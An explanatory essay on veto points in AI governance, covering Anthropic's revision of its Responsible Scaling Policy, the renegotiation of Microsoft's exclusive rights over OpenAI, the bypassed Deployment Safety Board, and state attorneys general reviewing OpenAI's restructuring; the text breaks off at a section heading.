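# When firms and governments renegotiate the constraints that AI governance forecasts rely on

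## Veto points and why they hold or give way

AI governance covers the laws, contracts, export rules and company policies that determine who may build advanced AI systems, with what equipment and on what terms. A governance forecast is a prediction about some part of this, such as whether a government will allow a chip sale, how fast a developer can grow, or whether a company will stop training a model it considers dangerous. Many of these forecasts depend on someone's power to refuse. A cloud company can decline to rent out its machines, a licensing office can withhold an export licence, and an app store can remove an app. A veto point is any place where one party's refusal can stop or delay an AI developer's plan. The party that can refuse is the holder, and the party that needs its consent is the bound party.

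A veto holder may agree to relax or drop a constraint, usually in return for something (a waiver), or the party it binds may reach its goal without the holder's consent (a bypass). AI companies and governments used both waivers and bypasses between 2019 and 2026, though some vetoes held.

A forecast can depend on a veto without mentioning it. Suppose a developer rents all its compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) from one cloud provider, under a contract that forbids it to rent elsewhere without the provider's consent. Microsoft once held rights of roughly this kind over OpenAI. Because the provider doubles the capacity it gives the developer every year, a forecaster concludes that the developer's compute will grow at most fourfold in two years. That limit holds only while the provider refuses to let the developer use other suppliers. If the provider consents, perhaps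 in return for a share of revenue, the developer can sign with three other clouds the next month, and the forecast fails even if it was right about how much the provider would build. The provider's continued refusal is a load-bearing assumption, meaning one whose failure would change the forecast's conclusion.

### Veto players, hold-up and renegotiation

The closest thing to a general theory of vetoes comes from the study of constitutions. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. A president, a legislative chamber or a party in a governing coalition can be one. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their aims diverge. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes and questions the usual view among political scientists that having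 more veto players lets a country commit more firmly but makes it slower to adapt.

Unlike senators, many veto holders in the AI industry are private firms that can openly sell their consent. The strength of a veto also depends heavily on whether the bound party needs consent from every holder or just one. A developer that needs both an export licence and a building permit faces two vetoes, while one that can rent from either of two cloud providers faces almost no veto, because each provider knows that the other may say yes.

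Economists' account of why firms integrate vertically, by making or owning an input they used to buy from others, also explains why a firm would go to the expense of escaping a veto when it could pay the holder. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) starts from investments that are worth much more inside one business relationship than outside it. Suppose a supplier spends 100 on a machine that suits a single customer and would fetch 20 from anybody else. Before buying the machine, the supplier can insist on a price that covers the 100. Afterwards the customer can reopen the deal and offer anything above 20, and the supplier does better to accept than to walk away. The exposed amount, here 80, is an appropriable quasi-rent. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) called the danger of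 such renegotiation "hold-up" and re-examined the relationship between General Motors and Fisher Body, which made its car bodies.

If one firm owns both the machine and the business that uses it, there is no other party to hold it up. The alternative is a long-term contract. Klein and colleagues thought that firms would lean towards ownership as assets grew more specialised, because they assumed that the costs of contracting would then rise faster than the costs of running everything in-house. Oliver Williamson, whose theory of the firm centres on the costs of making and policing contracts, gave much the same motive for integration.

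A veto that a forecast relies on can weaken as it is used. A developer that builds its systems around one supplier's chips gives that supplier the power to refuse a sale or charge extra for agreeing to it. The more aggressively the supplier uses this power, the more the developer stands to gain from designing its own chips.

Contract theory adds a different worry, that the parties to a contract meant to influence outsiders may later agree to cancel it. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considered an established firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of the market. The contract commits the firm to high output, so that the rival would lose money if it entered. But if the rival enters anyway, high output hurts the firm too, and the firm and its workers can both do better by canceling the contract and sharing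 what they save. Dewatripont found that if everyone has the same information, the contract doesn't deter the rival, because the rival can predict that it will be canceled.

A contract is renegotiation-proof when its parties would have no joint reason to change it later. Boukouras states the general rule that a contract without this property is not credible. The same rule applies to governance. If the two parties able to waive a constraint would both gain by waiving it, the constraint gives third parties little assurance, however firmly it is worded.

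However, private information can make a commitment hold. When the firm or its workers know something the other side does not, output can stay high after the rival enters, because the better-informed side cannot always propose a cut that the other has reason to trust. For the same reason, a licensing office that cannot tell how much harm a waiver would do may keep refusing one, even where a deal would have suited both sides.

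### A model with three numbers

To model this, let G be the bound party's gain from escaping the constraint, L the holder's loss from waiving it, and C the cost of a bypass.

- If L and C are both greater than G, the constraint holds. Buying the holder's consent and going around the holder both cost more than escape is worth.
- If L is smaller than both G and C, expect a waiver at a price between L and the smaller of G and C. The holder will not accept less than it loses, and the bound party will not pay more than it gains or more than a bypass would cost.
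- If C is smaller than both G and L, expect a bypass.

Suppose G = 10, L = 3 and C = 5. These and all the other numbers in the table are made up for illustration.

| G | L | C | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 | Waiver, at a price between 3 and 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 15 | Waiver, at a price between 3 and 10 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | Bypass |
| 10 | 12 | 15 | The constraint holds |

At a price of 4 in the top row, the bound party gains 6 and the holder gains 1, for a joint gain of 7. Raising C from 5 to 15 leaves the waiver in place but lets the holder charge up to 10 for it. The threat of a bypass therefore caps the price even when nobody uses the bypass.

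Suppose waiving the constraint also causes a harm of 20 to outsiders who have no part in the negotiation. Everyone taken together is then worse off by 13 (10 − 3 − 20; the price only moves money between the two parties). The waiver still goes ahead, because the harm to outsiders doesn't change G, L or C.

Protecting the outsiders would require both giving them a seat, so that the bound party needs their consent too, and raising C, the cost of a bypass, from 5 to above 10. With the seat alone, buying everybody's agreement would cost at least 23, which is more than any waiver is worth, but the bound party would take the bypass for 5 instead. If a bypass does the same harm as a waiver, the outsiders would still lose their 20. Proposals to add a new approval step often deal with consent but leave the cost of a bypass unchanged.

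The model makes an important simplification by counting the holder's loss only when the holder waives. If a bypass would cause the same loss of 3, refusing protects nothing and the holder should take any price above zero. The argument that "they will get it anyway" takes this form. It is a claim about C, so it is only as reliable as the estimate of C.

The model also leaves out several other things. The parties rarely know all three numbers, and may misjudge them or bluff. An official's own loss can differ from the public's. A minister may lose an election over a waiver that does the country little harm, or win one by granting a very harmful waiver. A holder that gives way once may also gain a reputation for it, which invites further requests. Some payments are illegal or impossible. A company cannot lawfully give a regulator 4 in cash, but it may be able to offer investment, jobs or a promise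 about its future conduct. The dispute is often entirely about whether such an offer counts as payment.

Three routes around or through a veto come up again and again, and each works on different numbers:

- An exclusivity deal is a contract that reserves a product, service or customer to one partner. It can create a veto, and loosening it can be one item in a larger trade.
- Vertical integration means paying a large sum early, for a chip design team or a data centre, so that C is low when the holder next refuses.
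- Jurisdiction shopping means choosing, or threatening to choose, the place whose rules suit the firm best. Moving is a bypass; the threat to move works on L, because an official who refuses may lose the jobs and taxes as well.

### When a company holds the veto over itself

In the extreme case, the company bound by a constraint also holds the veto over changing it. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The policy consisted of if-then rules that required specified safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not comply in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling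 Policy v3* (2026).

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes an escape clause that was in Anthropic's policy from the start. The first version had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". The second broadened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

The company could also simply rewrite the policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in the company's governance. Consultation is not consent, so in Tsebelis's terms the trust is no veto player here. (The same document does require the trust's approval for some risk reports, when Anthropic leans heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger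 from everyone else's. The trust has a real veto there, under a rule that the board can change without its agreement.)

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic used this freedom to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. It kept its existing safeguards and some conditional promises. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

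Anthropic's main stated reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels alone.

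Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would have to secure its models against state-backed thieves once the models became capable enough, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, saw no plausible way to do this in time without a pause or something close to it, potentially for years (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). He thought that declaring a model capable enough to trigger the requirement would have badly damaged the company for little public benefit, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that no model was.

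In the model, a pause of years makes G enormous, while by the collective action argument L is close to zero or even negative, because a lone pause would make nobody safer. The company that wants the change also holds the veto, so it has no compensation to negotiate and nobody to bypass. The constraint lasts only as long as the company thinks it worth keeping. It did last while its demands were modest. Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build protections against misuse that it would not otherwise have built, and the company considered the cost of those safeguards reasonable. The pause requirement was never tested, since Anthropic changed the rule before any pause fell due.

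Most critics did not argue that Anthropic should have kept its word at any cost. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he and Mowshowitz object that people had relied on it. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that a company that can change a commitment at any time has not committed itself to pausing. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding sceptic, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He had discounted it, more or less as Dewatripont's well-informed rival discounts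 the contract.

On balance, Williams and Freund side with Anthropic. They had doubted that it would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise that nobody would keep. They still see a loss, because an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a published report admitting high risk will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

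At least one forecast had rested on this veto. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force the company to pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and Mowshowitz reports that it stood at about 0% by April 2026, even though AI capabilities had advanced quickly in the meantime, which should have made a forced pause more likely. The forecast had not accounted for the company's ability to change the rule.

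Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers and users intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, which is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for the industry.

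So a company that is no longer committed to pausing may still pause for its own reasons, some of which may be reputational. Less than two weeks before Anthropic delayed training its latest model, and just before its stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety had joined a public statement attacking the company's safety record. Investors did not visibly punish the delay, and the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But one day's trading in a newly listed company, amid rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking, is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost.

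Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the step but thought it far too small, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Mowshowitz had promised in April to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself, and six weeks may or may not qualify. Anthropic will judge its own progress, and Amodei says the delay will run longer if the company is not satisfied by January.

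## Microsoft's exclusive rights over OpenAI

Anthropic could rewrite its pause policy whenever its board agreed, but OpenAI's constraint was harder to remove because Microsoft held contractual rights over its technology and had a financial interest in enforcing them. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion at the beginning of 2023, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider and, over time, the only other company with the right to sell OpenAI's models.

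Observers thought the contract guaranteed that OpenAI would keep needing Microsoft's cloud. They also expected Microsoft's commercial rights to end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of the work people do.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the AGI term as a limit on Microsoft. He told US senators in 2023 that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI, and that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", referring to the charity that then governed OpenAI's business (*Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a comic scenario that the financial columnist Matt Levine based on the same reading in 2023. In it, OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, sends its investors a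 cheque for the limited return it owes them and says "bye", and the investors can do nothing about it.

Microsoft's exclusive rights appeared to limit OpenAI's growth, but Scott Bickley, an adviser at the research firm Info-Tech, thought OpenAI's plans were too big for that limit to hold. He pointed to OpenAI's forecast that it would need 250 gigawatts of data centres (a gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor) and to the number of customers on Amazon's and Google's clouds. In Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026), he concluded that OpenAI had little choice but to "push the boundaries" of the agreement. A forecaster who treated exclusivity as a limit on OpenAI's growth would also have needed to ask whether it would last, since a higher forecast of demand makes that less likely.

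### The terms from 2019 to 2025

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison, who traced the AGI clause through seven years of announcements, remarks that a contract needs a more concrete definition. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake could argue for years over what counts as "most" work.

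The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft a veto that conflicted with a safety pledge in OpenAI's charter. Under this "merge and assist" pledge, OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that was closer to building AGI safely and would help it instead. The pledge was the top safety demand in the negotiations for Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft could veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation that drew on his notes. Anyone who expected the pledge to slow a race between developers was therefore also relying on Microsoft's consent, probably without knowing it.

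The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. Under the reported terms, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about $100 billion.

This test has little to do with the charter's definition. A very good but narrow product might earn $100 billion, and a system that outperformed most workers might earn much less if competitors sold something similar cheaply. The test also meant that Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay its early investors everything it had promised them, so the clause worked more like a loan ending on repayment than a safeguard that takes effect when a technology becomes dangerous.

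Microsoft had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity, and its cloud was the only one through which customers could get OpenAI's models. In January 2025 the companies loosened only the supply right, replacing it with a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to provide any new capacity, but could use another supplier if Microsoft declined.

If OpenAI wanted an extra gigawatt under the old terms, Microsoft could refuse, and OpenAI would have to do without it. The new terms let Microsoft keep the business only if it provided the gigawatt itself. This change came 15 months before the exclusivity over sales ended, and it removed the basis for forecasts that capped OpenAI's compute at whatever Microsoft chose to build. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, recounts that OpenAI had also arranged to run services on Google's cloud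 by the summer of 2025.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised the terms again in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for a change in its corporate form. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would give up its right of first refusal and that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's stake in the new company was roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. As payment for the waiver, the Azure contract is worth less to Microsoft than $250 billion, because that figure is revenue, not profit, and Microsoft has to pay for the data centres before it can earn it.

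OpenAI's API sales stayed exclusive to Azure until AGI, except for sales to US national security customers. (An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model and get answers back.) OpenAI could put its other products on any cloud and release some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The companies also changed the AGI clause. Previously, OpenAI could have declared AGI itself. It had an interest in doing so early, while Microsoft benefited if it never did. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The announcement did not include the experts' names or the test they would apply.

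Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This change attracted less attention than the panel but mattered more. A finding of AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusivity and OpenAI's payments to it, but Microsoft would keep its rights to the models.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies that the earlier contract had restricted it. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies described as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

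### A product outside the wording

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon announced a partnership that tested what remained of Microsoft's exclusivity. Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI and supply it with 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. The companies would expand their $38 billion cloud contract to $100 billion over eight years, according to Network World. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would become the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents. OpenAI and AWS would also build a "stateful runtime environment" and offer it on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models.

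The legal question depended mostly on the word "stateful". A stateless API keeps nothing between requests. If a shop's software sends a model the question "What is our refund policy?" and then "Does that cover sale items?", it has to send the first question and its answer again with the second, or the model will have no way to determine what "that" refers to. A stateful service stores the conversation, and perhaps the customer's files and a half-finished task, so the software sends only what is new. Agents that work on something for hours need this kind of memory.

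On the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft issued a joint statement saying that their terms had not changed and that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs. The October announcement had reserved "API products" for Azure without using the word "stateless," so its wording was broader on its face. Both documents summarize a contract that may have drawn the distinction all along. Still, the February wording left room for a product that OpenAI and Amazon could call stateful.

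The size of the gap depended on where the model would run. Developers usually build a stateful service by wrapping a model that has no memory in software that does. Each time an agent needs the model, the software sends it the relevant history, much as the shop's software did. On a reading that favours Microsoft, each of these requests is a stateless call. Under the joint statement, Azure would host any stateless calls that came out of a partnership with another company, and the statement named Amazon. Bickley pointed out that if Frontier only coordinated calls to a model on Azure, Microsoft would get paid for the usage.

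On the other reading, the customer buys one stateful product and Microsoft's exclusive rights don't cover the calls inside it, so the model can run on Amazon's machines. OpenAI and Amazon probably intended this reading, since they set aside the 2 gigawatts of Trainium partly for the stateful environment and Frontier. Software that only passed questions to Azure would need far less capacity. Bickley called the approach an attempt to "exploit a loophole".

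The joint statement also kept OpenAI's own products, "including Frontier", on Azure, although AWS was going to distribute Frontier. Both could be true if Amazon sold Frontier while Microsoft hosted it, but Amazon would then be selling a product that ran on its main rival's cloud.

In March the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against both companies. According to Reuters' summary, Microsoft executives thought the arrangement was unworkable and would violate the spirit, if not the letter, of the company's agreement with OpenAI. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper. The three companies were already in talks to settle the matter before Frontier's launch, according to the same report, and Microsoft never sued.

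### What Microsoft took for its consent

The talks ended with a waiver, which Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced on 27 April 2026 as part of an amended agreement. The agreement let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud, so the argument over the word "stateless" no longer mattered.

| Term | October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI may sell | API products on Azure only, except to US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first | OpenAI |
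| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI; rights continue through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, whatever happens with AGI, up to a total cap | Both |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from OpenAI products that Microsoft resells | None | Microsoft |
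| Microsoft's shareholding | Roughly 27% | Still a major shareholder | Neither |

Microsoft's clearest gain was that it no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own sales. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes this as what Microsoft got in exchange for ending exclusivity. Microsoft also gained some protection for the payments it receives from OpenAI. A finding of AGI in 2027 would have stopped those payments under the October terms, but under the April terms they continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley both take that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The announcement did not mention the expert panel.

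OpenAI gained the cap on its payments, but the companies did not disclose how large the cap is. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue, and the news aggregator Particle News, a weaker source, puts the cap at $38 billion. If both figures are right, and only payments made after April count, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue.

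Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is one reason it would agree, even though its own side was telling the press that it would win in court. Particle News estimates that the stake was worth about $228 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation at which OpenAI raised money in February. With a stake that size, Microsoft gains about $2.7 billion on paper for every $10 billion rise in OpenAI's value, including when the rise comes from selling on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft was also entitled to part of that revenue directly, as the February statement confirmed that the revenue share covered OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds.

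Microsoft also needed OpenAI to stay solvent. Early in 2026 Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion in cloud orders, and Foley notes that OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of it, or about $281 billion. OpenAI can honour those orders only if it keeps growing and raising money, and Bickley understood Amazon's $50 billion investment to depend on the delivery of Frontier. A successful lawsuit might therefore have deprived OpenAI, Microsoft's largest customer, of one of its largest investors.

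But Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI also gave it a reason to keep its exclusivity. In August, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported on an analysis of Microsoft's filings that tied around 70% of the company's AI revenue to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law credits the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models with boosting Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom. Customers who used Azure only for those models might now move to AWS and take other business with them. So the shareholding and the order book explain why Microsoft would rather settle with OpenAI than cripple it, but they don't show that Microsoft was happy to give up exclusivity.

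The bypass probably determined the timing of the amendment. OpenAI already had deals with Google and Amazon, and Foley writes that the amendment seemed to give "what was already happening Microsoft's official blessing". If OpenAI and Amazon had a fair chance of persuading a court to allow their stateful product, Microsoft was better off getting something in return for its consent while it still could. The outcome fits this account well, but nobody outside the companies knows how they rated their chances in court.

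Microsoft may have had other motives as well. Wes Miller, an analyst at Foley's firm, thought the change would help distract regulators who worried about Microsoft locking in its customers. His colleague David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while it worked with Anthropic. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave Berry's view some support when he testified in May that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. He had wanted to secure access to the partnership's technology while Microsoft built up its own abilities, and the freedom to pursue AGI that Microsoft won in October served that purpose.

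OpenAI used its new freedom within a day. On 28 April OpenAI (2026) launched its models, its coding agent Codex and a service called Bedrock Managed Agents on AWS, all in limited preview. OpenAI and Amazon must have prepared the launch before Microsoft's consent became public, since they can hardly have built all this in a day. OpenAI later made the models and Codex generally available on AWS. In August Amazon (2026) added two of OpenAI's models for cybersecurity work, for eligible customers only, and later offered GPT-6 Astra, then one of OpenAI's most capable models.

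By 1 December OpenAI (2026) claimed that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's, in less than six months there, but it gave no figures. Companies could also buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of its chatbot, through AWS's online marketplace. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) reports that OpenAI was offering $50,000 in AWS credits to each customer in essential services who wanted to use its security models, up to a total of $25 million, enough for 500 customers.

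Managed Agents, which helps customers build agents that keep their context over long tasks, closely matches the stateful product of February. It was still in public preview in December. Plain access to the models, which Azure's exclusivity had covered most clearly, reached general release first. The stateful design may have been more useful to OpenAI as a bargaining position than as a product, at least in its first year.

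### The Deployment Safety Board

The two companies also had a joint sign-off designed for safety. In a response to the British government before its AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran with OpenAI under processes dating from 2021. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to undergo review before its first release or a later deployment in a product. Staff gave the board detailed records of how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including adversarial test results. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of its own products. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that the joint board had reviewed.

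In 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of its founders. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing before the board had evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

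The *New Yorker* had published a fuller account in April, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine dated the test to 2022 and reported that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft's 2023 statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 could still be true if the review came after the test, but a review after the public has started using a model is not the check that the companies had described.

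Bypassing the board took Microsoft almost no effort. It already had the model and a search engine with millions of users, so the only obstacle was the need for the board's approval, which it could ignore without finding a new supplier or devising a clever contract. Amazon and OpenAI had gone to far more trouble over a cloud contract because Microsoft could have sued them for breaking it.

In a video deposition shown in court in May, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, described another way to bypass the board. She recalled Altman telling her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel. The *New Yorker* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI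 CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. But TechYes (2026) quotes Murati as calling her criticism of Altman "completely management related". She had wanted him to lead with clarity and not undermine her work.

Musk's lawyers used such episodes to argue that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. OpenAI disputed this, and Miller (2026) reports in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that several witnesses, including the company's "chief futurist", also rejected the claim. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. The jury sided with OpenAI, but it was not deciding whether the board worked.

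Campbell's evidence covers one test and Murati's one conversation, so they can't show how often the companies followed the process. But they show that the board depended on people choosing to submit to it.

Whether the board still exists is unclear. Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention it in their announcements of October 2025, February 2026 or April 2026. The headline figures in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) count reviews in Microsoft's own programme, more than 450 of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. This doesn't prove that the companies closed the board, since they had little reason to mention it in commercial announcements.

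The case that the April amendment removed a safety check is fairly weak. The exclusivity settled who could sell OpenAI's models and who got paid, and the companies had set up the board separately. OpenAI still evaluates its models and publishes a safety framework. Its products still normally ship first on Azure, where Microsoft does its own review. According to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), that review covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service. On this view, the two companies renegotiated an ordinary commercial contract and the public lost nothing.

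Microsoft did, however, lose a power that it might have used for safety. While Azure was the only outlet for the API, Microsoft could have kept a model from nearly all outside developers by declining to carry it. Now OpenAI could take the same model to Bedrock, because its promise to ship first on Azure has an exception for cases where Microsoft does not support the necessary capabilities. Nothing in the testimony suggests that Microsoft ever used this power for safety, and in India it was Microsoft that skipped the review.

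The AGI clause is harder to treat as an ordinary commercial term, because Altman had offered it to the Senate as a reason not to worry about Microsoft's influence. The senators had no say when the companies changed it, but they probably lost little from the April 2026 change. The $100 billion test had already tied the clause to investors' returns, and since October 2025 Microsoft would have kept OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI had been found.

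## The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

Two state attorneys general had a say over OpenAI's corporate form. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. When OpenAI later created a for-profit business to raise money, the nonprofit kept control of it. The nonprofit's board could in principle veto a product launch or merger that did not serve the mission.

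Supporters of nonprofit control expected it to keep investors' interests from determining safety decisions. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, so that most of the money would go to the nonprofit if the business became extraordinarily profitable.

The board's power had already proved hard to use. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors had the legal right to refuse, but the staff could have rebuilt much of the business elsewhere.

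### Why two states had a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors give away its assets, and the people it is meant to help are usually too scattered to do so, so the law gives the job to a public official. OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere.

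In the model with three numbers, a waiver could go ahead despite harming outsiders, because they had no part in the negotiation. In OpenAI's restructuring, the law had the outsiders represented by two elected attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. But what the two officials stood to lose by consenting differed from what humanity stood to lose.

The attorneys general also had a less direct veto than a licensing office has. Jennings eventually issued a "Statement of No Objection" rather than a permit. An attorney general who objected would probably have had to persuade a court to stop the restructuring, so much of their power came from the threat of a long lawsuit.

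### How the plan changed

Jennings opened her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, the business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would concentrate on philanthropy. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the conversion, points out that the nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety.

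In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to intervene. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company after all, but OpenAI did not concede the legal argument. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many of the petition's claims "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected to the revised plan. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject a proposal to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business, arguing that OpenAI as a whole had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. Robert Weissman, the group's co-president, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.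 If he is right, the states were working to preserve a veto that the nonprofit would not use.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if political resistance there threatened the restructuring. OpenAI replied that it had no plans to leave. On the day the states announced their decisions, Altman wrote that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

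OpenAI was also short of time. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, had led a funding round of up to $40 billion that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, which it obtained in the October contract. Bonta's office signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October, and both states announced the next day that they would not object.

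### The conditions

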